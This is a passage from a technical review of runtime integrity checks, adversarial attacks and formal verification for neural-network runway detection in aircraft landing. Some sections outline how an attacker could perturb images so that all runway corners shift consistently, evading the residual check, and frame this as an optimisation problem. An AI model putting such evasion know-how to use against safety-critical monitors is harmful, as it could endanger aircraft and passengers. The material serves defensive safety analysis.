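For each runway corner, the network predicts a position and an uncertainty, σ, in pixels. Training penalises both large errors and overconfidence, so the network should give a blurred corner a larger σ than a sharp one.

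PnP then fits a pose, giving less weight to the uncertain corners, and the software uses that pose to project the real corners back into the image. It divides the gap between each projected corner and the network's prediction by σ, the prediction's uncertainty, so a 3-pixel gap counts for more where σ is small. These scaled gaps form the residual vector, *r*.

Ordinary errors always leave some residual, so the test needs to allow for a normal amount. If the errors follow a bell curve with the predicted σ, the squared length of *r* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* − 6 degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of points. Four corners leave two. The system rejects the image if

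‖*r*‖ > τ

and the designers set τ according to how many false alarms they can accept. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues allow one in 100,000 images, which puts τ at about 4.8 for four corners. A camera that supplied ten images a second would then raise a false alarm on about one approach in 125, if errors in successive images were independent.

The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper appears to reverse this rule. It calculates the probability density at the measured residual and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold, which would discard the best fits and keep the worst. The paper's description of its results matches the rule given here, and so does the 2026 version.

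The test also depends on realistic uncertainties (σ). If σ is too small, ordinary errors trigger false alarms, and if it is too large, the test can miss real faults. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing each σ by about 20%.

### The misplaced runway end

Valentin and colleagues trained three networks on 10,093 LARD images and tested them on 1,261 others. The average corner error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels with the soft-argmax method described earlier, and between 1.5 and 10.6 pixels with a conventional output layer. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

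Those are pixels in a cropped image 224 pixels square. When the runway was too large for the crop, the software repeatedly halved the image's resolution until the runway fitted, so one pixel of error close to the runway could be four or more in the original image. The researchers also split the images at random, which almost certainly put pictures of the same runways in both the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset but avoided a random split, because pictures of one runway are so alike that such a split leaks information into the test. Accuracy could therefore be worse on a runway that was not in the training images.

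To test the check, the researchers imitated a mistake they describe as common, in which the network places the far end of the runway much too close. They moved the far end's assumed position by 184 m in every test image and recalculated the residual. The altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose fits both correct near corners and far corners that are 184 m out of place.

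This is good evidence that the check catches a large error at one end of the runway. The researchers tried only one size of error, so the test does not show how small an error the check can detect. They also altered the numbers rather than the images, and no attacker was involved.

### Errors that leave no residual

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues write the residual as

*r* = (*I* − *HH*†)(*v* + *f*)

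Here *v* is ordinary noise and *f* is the fault, both in units of the expected error. For four corners, *v* and *f* each contain eight numbers, one horizontal and one vertical per corner. The matrix *H* describes how far each corner moves in the image when the pose changes slightly. *H*† gives the change in pose that best explains a given movement of the corners. Multiplying an error by *HH*† therefore keeps the part that a change in pose could explain, and multiplying it by *I* − *HH*† keeps the rest.

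PnP interprets any part of a fault that matches a movement of the aircraft as real movement, so only the rest appears in the residual that the test checks. If the whole fault matches a possible movement, the residual contains only noise, however large the fault is. Four corners can be wrong in eight independent ways, but six combinations of those errors look like changes in pose, so the test can detect only the other two. With 20 points, it can detect 34 out of 40, but it still can't detect the six that look like changes in pose.

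Suppose the example camera is 1 km from a runway 3 km long, and an attacker wants the aircraft to appear 10 m to one side. The attacker must move the near corners in the image by about 74 pixels and the far corners, 4 km away, by about 18, all in the same direction. The image then passes the test, and the system gives misleading guidance by reporting a position that is wrong by 10 m.

That calculation assumes that the aircraft's attitude (its roll, pitch and heading) is fixed. If PnP must also estimate attitude from the image, smaller changes are enough. Sideways movement and roll both displace the near corners more than the far ones, so a false roll can cancel most of the displacement from a false sideways shift. At the 150 m height used in Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' simulation, a false shift of 10 m combined with a false roll of about 4° moves the near corners by about 12 pixels and the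 far ones by 3. On a normal 3° path, the aircraft would be only about 52 m up at the same distance from the runway. The same 10 m shift would then require about 11° of false roll and would move the near corners by about 35 pixels and the far ones by about 9.

The cropping step makes the required change even smaller. Under the 2025 paper's rule, the software would have to halve this camera's image at least twice to fit the runway into the crop at a height of 150 m, so a 12-pixel movement in the original image would be 3 pixels or fewer in the image the network receives. An airliner's inertial unit could easily be used to detect a 4° error in roll, but only if the software compares the unit's measurement with the roll estimated from the image.

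Whether a small change to the image can move all the corners in the right way is an empirical question. An attacker would have to solve

maximise over *a* in *A*: *d*( *g*(*a*(*x*)), *p* ), subject to ‖*r*‖ ≤ τ

which is the search described at the start, with the residual test added as a constraint. No one appears to have published such a search for a runway. The one in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* comes closest, but Theau and Ducoffe looked for the largest position error without regard to the residual. Rotating the whole image would also be a weak test of this check. A rotated picture of a runway is the correct view from a rolled aircraft, so only the network's own mistakes would leave a residual. Their code is public, so adding the constraint should not be difficult.

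An attack could plausibly evade this check or be caught by it. The corner positions come from one network and share most of its internal calculations, so a disturbance could easily move them together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. But to shift the computed position much without leaving a residual, an attack has to move the near and far corners by different amounts in a fixed ratio. If every corner moves by the same number of pixels, PnP computes a small change in heading or pitch, and the computed position changes much less. A printed pattern beside one corner would probably affect that corner most and so leave a residual.

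### How large an undetected error can be

Because an image can pass the test and still give a wrong position, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault of an assumed kind. The system compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe at that stage of the approach. If the protection level is higher, the system signals that it is unavailable, and the aircraft loses its guidance.

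For each direction, the protection level is

PL = *g* λ + *k* σₚ

The first term covers an undetected fault, where *g* is the position error per unit of residual for the worst fault considered, and λ is the residual size at which the test becomes reliable enough. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σₚ is the expected position error and *k* is a safety factor. The researchers allow a total risk of one in 100,000 and assume each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of a fault. For four corners, this makes λ about 7 and *k* about 4.6.

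Both terms are proportional to the network's pixel error, so halving that error halves the bound. The results below are for a camera 2 km from the runway on a 3° path, with four runway corners and a typical error of 1 pixel.

| Direction | Attitude found from the image | Attitude already known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m |
| Height | 24 to 52 m | about 6 m |

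Four corners alone are not enough, because an aircraft cannot land on a 50 m wide runway with a sideways bound of 24 m or more. The 2.5 m bound would be useful, and the improvement comes from knowing the aircraft's attitude. Without it, sideways movement seen from straight ahead looks much like roll and heading changes, as in the false-roll example.

The figures in the last column are optimistic because the calculation treats the attitude as exact. A heading error of 0.1° shifts the whole image by about 13 pixels in this camera. At 2 km, that would move the computed position about 4 m sideways and leave a residual large enough to fail the test. A working system would have to include the uncertainty of the inertial unit and of the camera's mounting, which would put the bounds somewhere between the two columns. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* found a related problem in real landing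 images. Its uncertainty estimates were accurate for the corners but less accurate for the aircraft's position. The paper attributes this partly to treating the camera's calibration as exact and partly to the approximation that converts pixel errors to position errors, which becomes inaccurate at long range. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use a similar approximation.

Using more points also reduces the along-track bound. At 1 km, it falls from the figure of over 400 m mentioned earlier, which used four points, to under 26 m with 30 points. The simulated aircraft was 150 m up, or 8.5° above the start of the runway, so the figures for a normal approach would differ. The extra points lie along the runway's plain painted edges, where a network has little to distinguish one point from the next. The corners of threshold stripes and other markings would be easier to locate, though they look small from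 a distance.

### Why the bounds do not cover an attacker

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues state that without assumptions about the fault, the protection level is infinite, because a fault that matches a change in pose can be any size. They therefore assume that only a limited number of points are wrong at once. To detect a fault, the correct points must be able to determine the pose by themselves, which requires

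number of faulty points ≤ *n* − *m*/2

where *m* is the number of unknowns. With four corners and six unknowns, the limit is one. Any three corners fit some pose perfectly, so the system can tell that a corner is wrong but not which one, and has to discard the image. If the attitude is known, there are three unknowns and the limit rises to two.

The calculation also assumes that faults at different points are independent. If each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both corners in a particular pair are wrong is one in 100 million, and the chance for all four is one in 10 quadrillion. The method can then ignore multiple faults because they add almost nothing to the total risk.

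It is doubtful that corner errors are independent, even without an attacker. In the 2025 test, a single mistake about the runway's far end misplaced two corners. If such a mistake were as common as a single wrong corner, the method would underestimate its probability by a factor of 10,000. The test caught this error because the misplaced corners fitted no possible pose, but the four-corner protection level does not cover it. GPS engineers have decades of records on how often satellites fail. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that no such records exist for networks that locate runway corners, so their figure of one in 10,000 for a wrong corner is an assumption.

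The assumption that corner errors are independent does not hold against an attacker. Someone who wants a false position to pass the test will try to move all four corners together. The probability of success depends on the attacker's skill and access, so it cannot be calculated by multiplying the failure rates of individual corners. GPS monitoring has the same weakness, because a spoofer who forges every satellite signal so that they all agree leaves no inconsistency to detect.

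Extra points still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to move 20 or 30 points consistently instead of four, and any that lag behind leave a residual. But the drop from 400 m to 26 m measures protection against rare, independent faults, not a limit on what an attacker can do. Monitoring two faults at once, which requires at least five points, raises the bound, but it still doesn't limit an attacker.

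### Recognising an unfamiliar image

The residual test examines the network's output. Input validation can reject an image earlier, for example because it differs too much from the training images.

A network's reported uncertainties are a poor substitute for such a check. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* tested an Airbus system on images from a real approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, in fog, which were unlike its training data. The system failed on several images, and its uncertainties did not consistently increase. A Kalman filter using those uncertainties would give too much weight to bad positions. The paper recommends also checking for unfamiliar inputs and checking the navigation solution as a whole.

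Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of check on a runway detector. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude to determine whether the aircraft was inside the operational design domain. The second rejected an image if its brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was outside the range seen in training. The third rejected detections whose values inside the network looked unlike those of correct detections.

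Researchers tested the checks on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen. The detector made a mistake in 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule that counted a box as wrong if its overlap with the true box was below 70%. Together the checks rejected about half of the mistakes, but also many images without mistakes. The table is calculated from the researchers' published rates.

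| Check | Images rejected | Mistakes among rejected images | Mistakes among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The checks rejected half of the mistakes, but they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the mistakes. Only the check on the network's internal values did much better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the first check, since a system should reject an image from outside its domain even if the detector is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks reject too many good images for a safety-critical system.

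The image statistics were much better at finding damaged images. With strong blur or even slight random noise, they caught every mistake but rejected nearly every image. They were less reliable when the damage was subtle, catching 37% of the mistakes in light simulated fog and only 16% with a moderate frosted-glass blur. The check on internal values worked poorly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the detector was wrong in 82% of images, and this check caught 6% of the mistakes.

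None of these tests included an adversarial perturbation. Dario and colleagues classify such attacks as errors on familiar-looking images and expect only a check inside the network to find them. That may be too pessimistic about pixel-level attacks, because an attack that slightly changes every pixel resembles the random noise that the image statistics detected. A pattern covering a small part of the image would affect those statistics less. Because four numbers describe very little of an image, an attacker who knew the four quantities and their limits could also design a perturbation that stayed within them.

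### Widening the runway box

Conformal prediction handles bad detections by adding a margin to the network's output instead of rejecting the image. The margin is large enough that the result contains the true value a chosen percentage of the time. In a landing system, the output is the box around the runway, and the second network cannot locate a corner that the box cuts off.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to two YOLO detectors. Using images in which the runway's position was known, they measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short of the real runway and sorted the results. For a target of 70%, they divided the allowed 30% chance of failure equally among the four sides, so each side needed a margin that was large enough in 92.5% of the images.

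The widened boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, slightly better than the target. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and method. The original boxes scored about 97 or 98 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure that requires only substantial overlap. The score fell to about 1 when the box also had to contain the whole runway, and adding the margins raised it to between 53 and 57.

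The method therefore fixes a problem that the usual score doesn't reveal, but a box that misses part of the runway in one image out of four is far from good enough for landing. Lowering the failure rate requires more calibration images. When the permitted failure rate, α, is divided among the box's four sides, a finite margin requires at least 4/α − 1 images. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,999 images, more than the 2,315 in the study's entire test set. For one in 100,000, it is almost 400,000.

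Zouzou and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used to set the margins. The guarantee is also an average over many images, so a system could meet its target overall and still fail nearly every time in certain light. An attacker deliberately breaks the resemblance condition by choosing an image the detector handles badly. The attacker doesn't need to know the margin, because a box that has moved to another object will miss the runway even with an extra 12 pixels.

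### Patch detectors and attackers who know about them

Another group of defences looks for adversarial patches and removes them before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 such defences. The tests used 94 patches designed to hide people from 11 detectors, whose internals the attackers knew.

Without a defence, the detectors scored an average of 31 out of 100 for finding people. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 77 and took about 0.07 seconds per image. Another, PAD, scored almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time an airliner at 140 knots travels over 2 km. In their worst cases, NutNet scored 56 and PAD scored 41.

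Patches that looked like natural pictures were harder to remove. Against two such attacks, the six defences examined closely raised the score by at most 13 points, and some made no difference. But these patches also did less harm. Without a defence, the score stayed above 70, compared with 34 to 44 for three more conspicuous types. An attacker may have to choose between a patch that works well and one that escapes detection.

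Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the narrow range of patches on which many defences were trained. Retraining three of them on a wider collection improved their scores by about 15 points on average. The gain did not always extend to patches missing from the collection. On one such type, retraining raised one defence's score from 4 to 71 but another's only from 18 to 22.

The researchers also designed attacks against specific defences, knowing fully how each one worked, and many of the defences became much less effective. One checks for abrupt changes in brightness, so a smoother patch avoids it. Two others held up better because they check for properties that help a patch work, such as unusually strong responses inside the detector, and suppressing those properties also weakens the attack.

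PAD also held up well, because it relies on a large, complex network that makes it hard for an attacker to calculate a useful gradient. But some search methods need no gradient, as the rotation tests on runway images showed, so PAD's resistance may partly reflect the type of attack the researchers tried.

The benchmark also included two defences with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows, provided the number and size of patches stay within set limits. The two defences scored 68 to 71 with one or two patches, while PAD and NutNet scored at least 80 on the same tests. Proofs that engineers complete before flight involve a similar trade-off between certainty and performance.

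On a runway, any of these defences might remove markings that the landing system needs. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes misclassified people as patches and removed them. A runway's threshold stripes and painted numbers are bold, high-contrast patterns on a plain surface, so a patch detector trained on other scenes might remove them too. Retraining it on runway images would reduce that risk, but it would also teach the detector to ignore bold painted shapes on runways, which an attacker could imitate.

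An attacker who knows about the residual test can aim for corner errors that pass it, but the test has no learned weakness to exploit, and publishing its rule doesn't make any given set of errors harder to detect. To pass, the errors must move the corners as a real change in pose would. Fewer errors can do this when the aircraft's attitude is known and the test uses more points. A patch detector puts no comparable limit on what a new patch might do.

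## Mathematical proofs of robustness for runway vision

The checks described so far look for errors during the approach. Before an aircraft ever flies, engineers can also use formal verification, which proves that no change within a defined set can push a network's output past a limit. In symbols, the claim is

for every *x* in Ω(*x*₀): *f*(*x*) is in *S*

Here *x*₀ is one stored image, Ω(*x*₀) is a set of altered versions of it, *f* is the network and *S* is the set of acceptable outputs. Ω(*x*₀) might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. A search for failures tests only some of these images, while a proof covers them all.

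A verification tool may prove a claim, find a counterexample, or fail to decide. A method is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Most fast methods are sound but incomplete, so a failed proof does not mean the network is unsafe.

### How bounds become loose

A toy network with two inputs shows the main difficulty:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

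*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The max(0, ·) operation, called a ReLU, is the usual source of nonlinearity in image networks. With inputs of 2 and 1, the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn.

| Quantity | Range from interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
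| *x*₁ | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| *h*₁ | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| *h*₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| *y* | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The lower bound of 1.6 combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 1.9, with the largest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 2.1, but *x*₁ cannot have both values at once. If safety required *y* to stay above 1.7, the network would be safe, but this method could not prove it. The excess width also compounds with each layer. If every layer doubled the width of the range, ten layers would make it about a thousand times too wide.

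A tighter method, CROWN, bounds each quantity with straight-line functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the toy network, *x*₁ then cancels out, and CROWN finds the true range. It loses accuracy when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. If that input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at zero, where the true output is 0. Exact tools such as Marabou, which the taxiing experiments used, avoid this error by treating the ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. However, *n* such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

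### Bounding the overlap with the runway

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied these methods to a runway detector. Their technique, IBP IoU (also called VerifIoU), bounds a standard score for how well a predicted box matches the true one:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

An existing tool first calculates a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. IBP IoU then finds the lowest score those ranges allow, which had to be at least 0.5.

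Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the first step shows that each side of the predicted box is within 5 pixels of the true one. Ordinary interval arithmetic divides the smallest possible overlap by the largest union it can construct and gets a score of 0.40, even though no single box produces both. Cohen and colleagues noticed that the score never falls as any one coordinate moves towards its true value. The worst box must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. Here the worst one is 5 pixels too small on every side and scores 0.675, so the detector passes.

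The researchers tested 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken between about 600 m and 2 km from the runway. The table shows the share of images proved robust when CROWN supplied the ranges. Pixel brightness is on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Largest change | Ordinary interval arithmetic | Exact overlap bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
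| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

When simple interval bounds supplied the ranges instead, the researchers could not prove a single image.

The exact bound is a clear improvement, but the changes are tiny. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one level, which is less than the file's rounding error. The brightness changes are one or two levels, far less than a passing cloud would cause.

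The detector is also much simpler than those used in practice. It has six layers, takes images of 256 by 256 pixels and always outputs one box, with no confidence score, so the proofs can't rule out that a YOLO detector would miss the runway or select another object instead. The score threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, since a box covering exactly half of the runway meets it and could cut off two of the four corners.

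### The two-stage figure

Cohen and colleagues also estimated how much noise a complete chain could tolerate. They could prove their detector robust on every image with noise of up to 2 in 10,000. For the second stage, which locates the runway's corners, they quoted a limit of 1 in 100 million from Kouvaros and colleagues' 2023 study of a different network. They took the smaller number as the limit for both stages together.

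A change of 1 in 100 million is about 400,000 times smaller than one brightness level. For most brightness values, it is below the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers networks usually calculate with. The proofs no longer covered every image at the next limit tested, but this doesn't mean the second network fails just above 1 in 100 million. The quoted results fall to zero at 1 in 1,000, and the comparison gives no noise figures in between.

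Taking the smaller number is not a valid way to combine the proofs, because the second network receives an image cropped to the first network's box. If noise moves that box by even one pixel, the crop shifts, and many of its pixels change by far more than 1 in 100 million. The second proof assumes a fixed crop, so it doesn't apply then. A valid proof would have to show that the box doesn't move, or cover every crop the first network could produce.

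Another problem is that the same table combines results for 90% and 80% of images. If each stage is safe on 90% of images, both may be safe on only 80%, because the stages can fail on different images. The combination, which Cohen and colleagues call naive, is best read as evidence that locating corners is the harder stage to verify.

### A classifier for objects on the runway

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proved robustness to much larger changes, but for an easier task. They studied a network that classifies images taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the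 researchers tried to prove that small changes to those 1,145 images would not alter its answers.

| Largest change | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise, 0.10 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| Brightness, 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, 10% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast, 50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |

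The noise and brightness figures cover the 1,097 images for which the analysis finished in time, so they leave out 48 of the hardest cases.

Noise is harder to withstand because it can change all 1,024 pixels independently, while a brightness change has only one variable. Elboher and colleagues represent brightness as one extra input that feeds equally into every pixel, so Marabou only has to search over that input. But their formula doesn't cap pixel values at white, so a pixel at 0.8 that brightens by 0.5 becomes 1.3, whereas a real camera would record 1.0. The set they verified therefore excludes overexposed images, even though glare is one of the more likely disturbances.

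Computing time was a serious constraint. The researchers allowed up to 6.25 hours for each question and 80 hours for each image. Successful proofs took about five minutes on average with noise of 0.05 and about half an hour with noise of 0.10. The researchers could skip nearly 60% of the runs because a proof of robustness to a large change also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change also disproves robustness to any larger one.

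### From a pose limit to a limit for each keypoint

Neither study proves anything about the aircraft's position. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) came closer by starting from the largest acceptable pose error and working back to the network. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, tested the method on overhead images of a parked airliner with 23 keypoints. The system they tested uses PnP, as vision-based landing systems do.

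PnP is nonlinear, so they approximated it near the correct pose with a linear formula:

δξ ≈ *M* δ*v*

where δ*v* lists the keypoint errors in pixels, δξ is the resulting pose error, and *M* describes how strongly each keypoint affects the pose. They then gave each keypoint its own error limit, *e*ⱼ, such that

Σⱼ |*M*ᵢⱼ| *e*ⱼ ≤ *b*ᵢ

for each of the six pose quantities, where *b*ᵢ is the largest acceptable error in that quantity. The absolute values make the formula assume that every keypoint error pushes the pose in the same direction. Among the limits that satisfy it, the method looks for the most generous set.

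The last step is to verify that each keypoint stays within its error limit. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores for possible positions. Luo and colleagues average the scores over blocks whose size matches the keypoint's limit. If the correct block always has the highest average, the keypoint stays within its limit. Existing tools can verify this condition as they would a classifier, treating each block as a class.

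The set of changes is more realistic than noise. It contains every blend of an original image with up to four altered versions, in which people, vehicles or other objects appear near the aeroplane or partly cover it. The researchers first tested a network with 657,000 parameters, allowing rotation errors of 10° and position errors of 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes. They proved that errors stayed within these limits in about 55% of cases when the objects were beside the aeroplane and 28% to 42% when they covered part of it. With limits 50% looser, these figures rose to 86% to 89% and 50% to 74%. The average time ranged from 12 seconds to just under two minutes. For a network with about 12 million parameters, the slower of two tests took an average of 26 minutes and proved 94% of cases.

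The proof has two weak points. Because PnP is not linear, keypoint errors inside the limits can occasionally produce a pose error outside them. This happened in about 0.1% of simulated cases at the tighter limits, so the result for the pose is highly probable but not proved. The method also assumes that each heatmap has one symmetrical peak. Luo and colleagues found this roughly true in ordinary and altered images, but an attack could split the peak in two, which would mislead a network that uses soft-argmax.

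### Limits on all keypoints together

Separate limits on each keypoint's error are very conservative, because the errors often cancel out. When Luo and colleagues randomly generated acceptable pose errors, only about 3 in 100,000 moved the keypoints by amounts within those limits.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a joint limit on keypoint errors instead of separate ones. In its small example, with two keypoints in an image of 3 by 3 pixels, the pose stays acceptable if the four horizontal and vertical errors add up to between −1 and 1. The joint limit allows 30 combinations of errors. Separate limits allow only three, in which the first keypoint moves sideways by at most one pixel and the second doesn't move.

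The method first calculates a set containing every heatmap the network could produce. It then uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for heatmaps in that set whose highest points break the joint rule. If there are none, the keypoints are provably safe. If there are any, the result is undecided, because the set is larger than necessary and the network might never produce those heatmaps.

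The table compares the two methods on the parked-aeroplane images with one object beside the aeroplane. For the random tests, Luo and Liu tried 100 blends of each image and counted the image as safe if all 100 met the limit.

| Rotation limit | Position limits | Passed random tests | Proved, separate limits | Proved, joint limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 47.5% | 99.5% |
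| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 0% | 71.6% |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 0% | 10.3% |

This is a large advance, since the older method proved nothing at limits of 5° or less. The joint method still does much worse when objects cover the aeroplane. With four such objects and a 2° limit, it proved 21% of cases. At the tightest limit, the percentages cover only 97 of the 200 images, because the network was not accurate enough on the other 103 even without changes.

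A joint limit would also suit a runway, because it restricts the corner errors that shift the pose, which the residual test misses, and allows those that cancel out. Nobody appears to have tried it on runway images. Computing the pose from the keypoints would still depend on the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate as the errors grow.

### Deriving the images from geometry

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, took a different route. Instead of verifying a finished network around stored photographs, they wrote a program that draws a flat object of known shape, such as runway markings, as the camera would see it from any pose. They trained a network on these black-and-white images and tested it on a grid of about 5.8 million poses. Their bound on the error at any pose in the region, including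 those between grid points, is

error ≤ (δ + η)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. *L*₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and *L*₂ limits how fast the network's output changes with the image.

For the runway markings, ε was 1.96 m and the terms for the gaps between grid points added 7 cm, for a total position bound of 2.03 m. The rotation bound was 31°. But the markings were a model 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, so the position bound was at least half the viewing distance. The network's typical error was about 13 cm.

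The bound between grid points is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that a small enough movement changes the image by a proportionally small amount. In a black-and-white image, an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel completely, so no finite *L*₁ can be correct for every pair of nearby poses. The reported error tests used only poses from the grid, so they did not check the bound between grid points.

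An advantage of this approach is that it can cover concentrated patterns. If a disturbance changes *n* pixels, the bound grows by *L*₂√*n*, whether the pixels are scattered or form a patch. With the published constant, a patch of 31 by 31 pixels would add about 12 mm to the position bound, but 12° to the rotation bound. Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude large obstructions and lighting changes across the whole image because these alter too many pixels.

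The network gave an answer for every test image, while conventional methods using PnP solved between 49% and 94% of the runway cases, depending on the method. This is not clearly an advantage for landing, because misleading guidance, such as an answer wrong by half the viewing distance, can be worse than no guidance.

### How far the proofs reach

Except for Santa Cruz and colleagues' bound, each proof applies only to one stored image and its altered versions. Every new approach produces new images that these proofs don't cover, and most of the methods are far too slow to verify them as they arrive. A camera taking ten images a second would record about 800 in the 80-second approach segment described earlier. Elboher and colleagues needed five minutes for each 32-by-32-pixel image, and at that rate verifying all 800 would take almost three days. Engineers can instead verify many representative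 images before flight, but the claim that the rest will behave similarly is then statistical.

The choice of Ω matters even more against an attacker. A printed pattern changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof that assumes no pixel changes by more than 0.0004 does not cover it. Blending images leaves a less obvious gap. If one image shows a vehicle on the left and another shows it on the right, the blends contain two half-transparent vehicles rather than one vehicle in the middle. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their set leaves out moving objects and changes of viewpoint.

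The test on the 12-million-parameter network shows that verification is no longer limited to toy models, so size is a weaker objection than it was. But the test altered only small squares of the image and allowed rotation errors of 15°. None of these studies proves that a complete vision-based landing system is accurate enough to keep an aircraft on the runway.

### The case for limited proofs

Elboher and colleagues argue that efficient attacks can find failures but can't certify that there are none. With the rotated runway images, for example, a landing chain that survived the gradient attack would have looked safe until someone tried the DIRECT search. A proof over the same range of angles would have remained true whatever search came next, so it could count for more than a record of failed attacks when a manufacturer seeks approval.

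Luo and Liu's results show that testing can leave a lot of uncertainty. With four objects beside the aeroplane and a 2° limit, 189 of 190 images passed random tests, but the researchers could prove only 118 of them safe. The other 71 may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it, or they may fail for a blend that the researchers didn't test.

The case for proofs is strongest for natural disturbances with few variables, such as a change in brightness, because a proof can cover most of the conditions the camera will be used in and the computation is manageable. The case is much weaker for deliberate patterns, because the defender has to specify in advance what the attacker may do. A proof is still useful against them if it forces the attacker to make a larger change, which pilots or other sensors are more likely to notice. The noise limits proved for the runway detector are too small to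 force such a change.

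## What aviation regulators ask for as evidence

If a manufacturer applied in December 2026 for approval of a runway detector in Europe and the United States, both authorities would apply their ordinary safety rules. These require a system to do its job, and the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. Neither authority appears to have a binding rule specifically for neural networks on aircraft, so the manufacturer would have to agree on the evidence with each, starting from guidance and drafts.

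### Europe

EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the people using it. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human involvement. A detector that gives pilots an independent check on the ILS would probably be Level 1. A system that steers the aircraft while a pilot supervises would be Level 2, and one that lands the aircraft after its only pilot is incapacitated would be Level 3.

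EASA's main guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is a concept paper from March 2024. A draft of a new version adds Level 3, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. Neither version is law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which bind the applicant.

The 2024 paper calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data and the training process as well as the finished network. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that, as part of this, EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells, each covering a narrow range of every condition, then checking the data and the network's stability in each cell.

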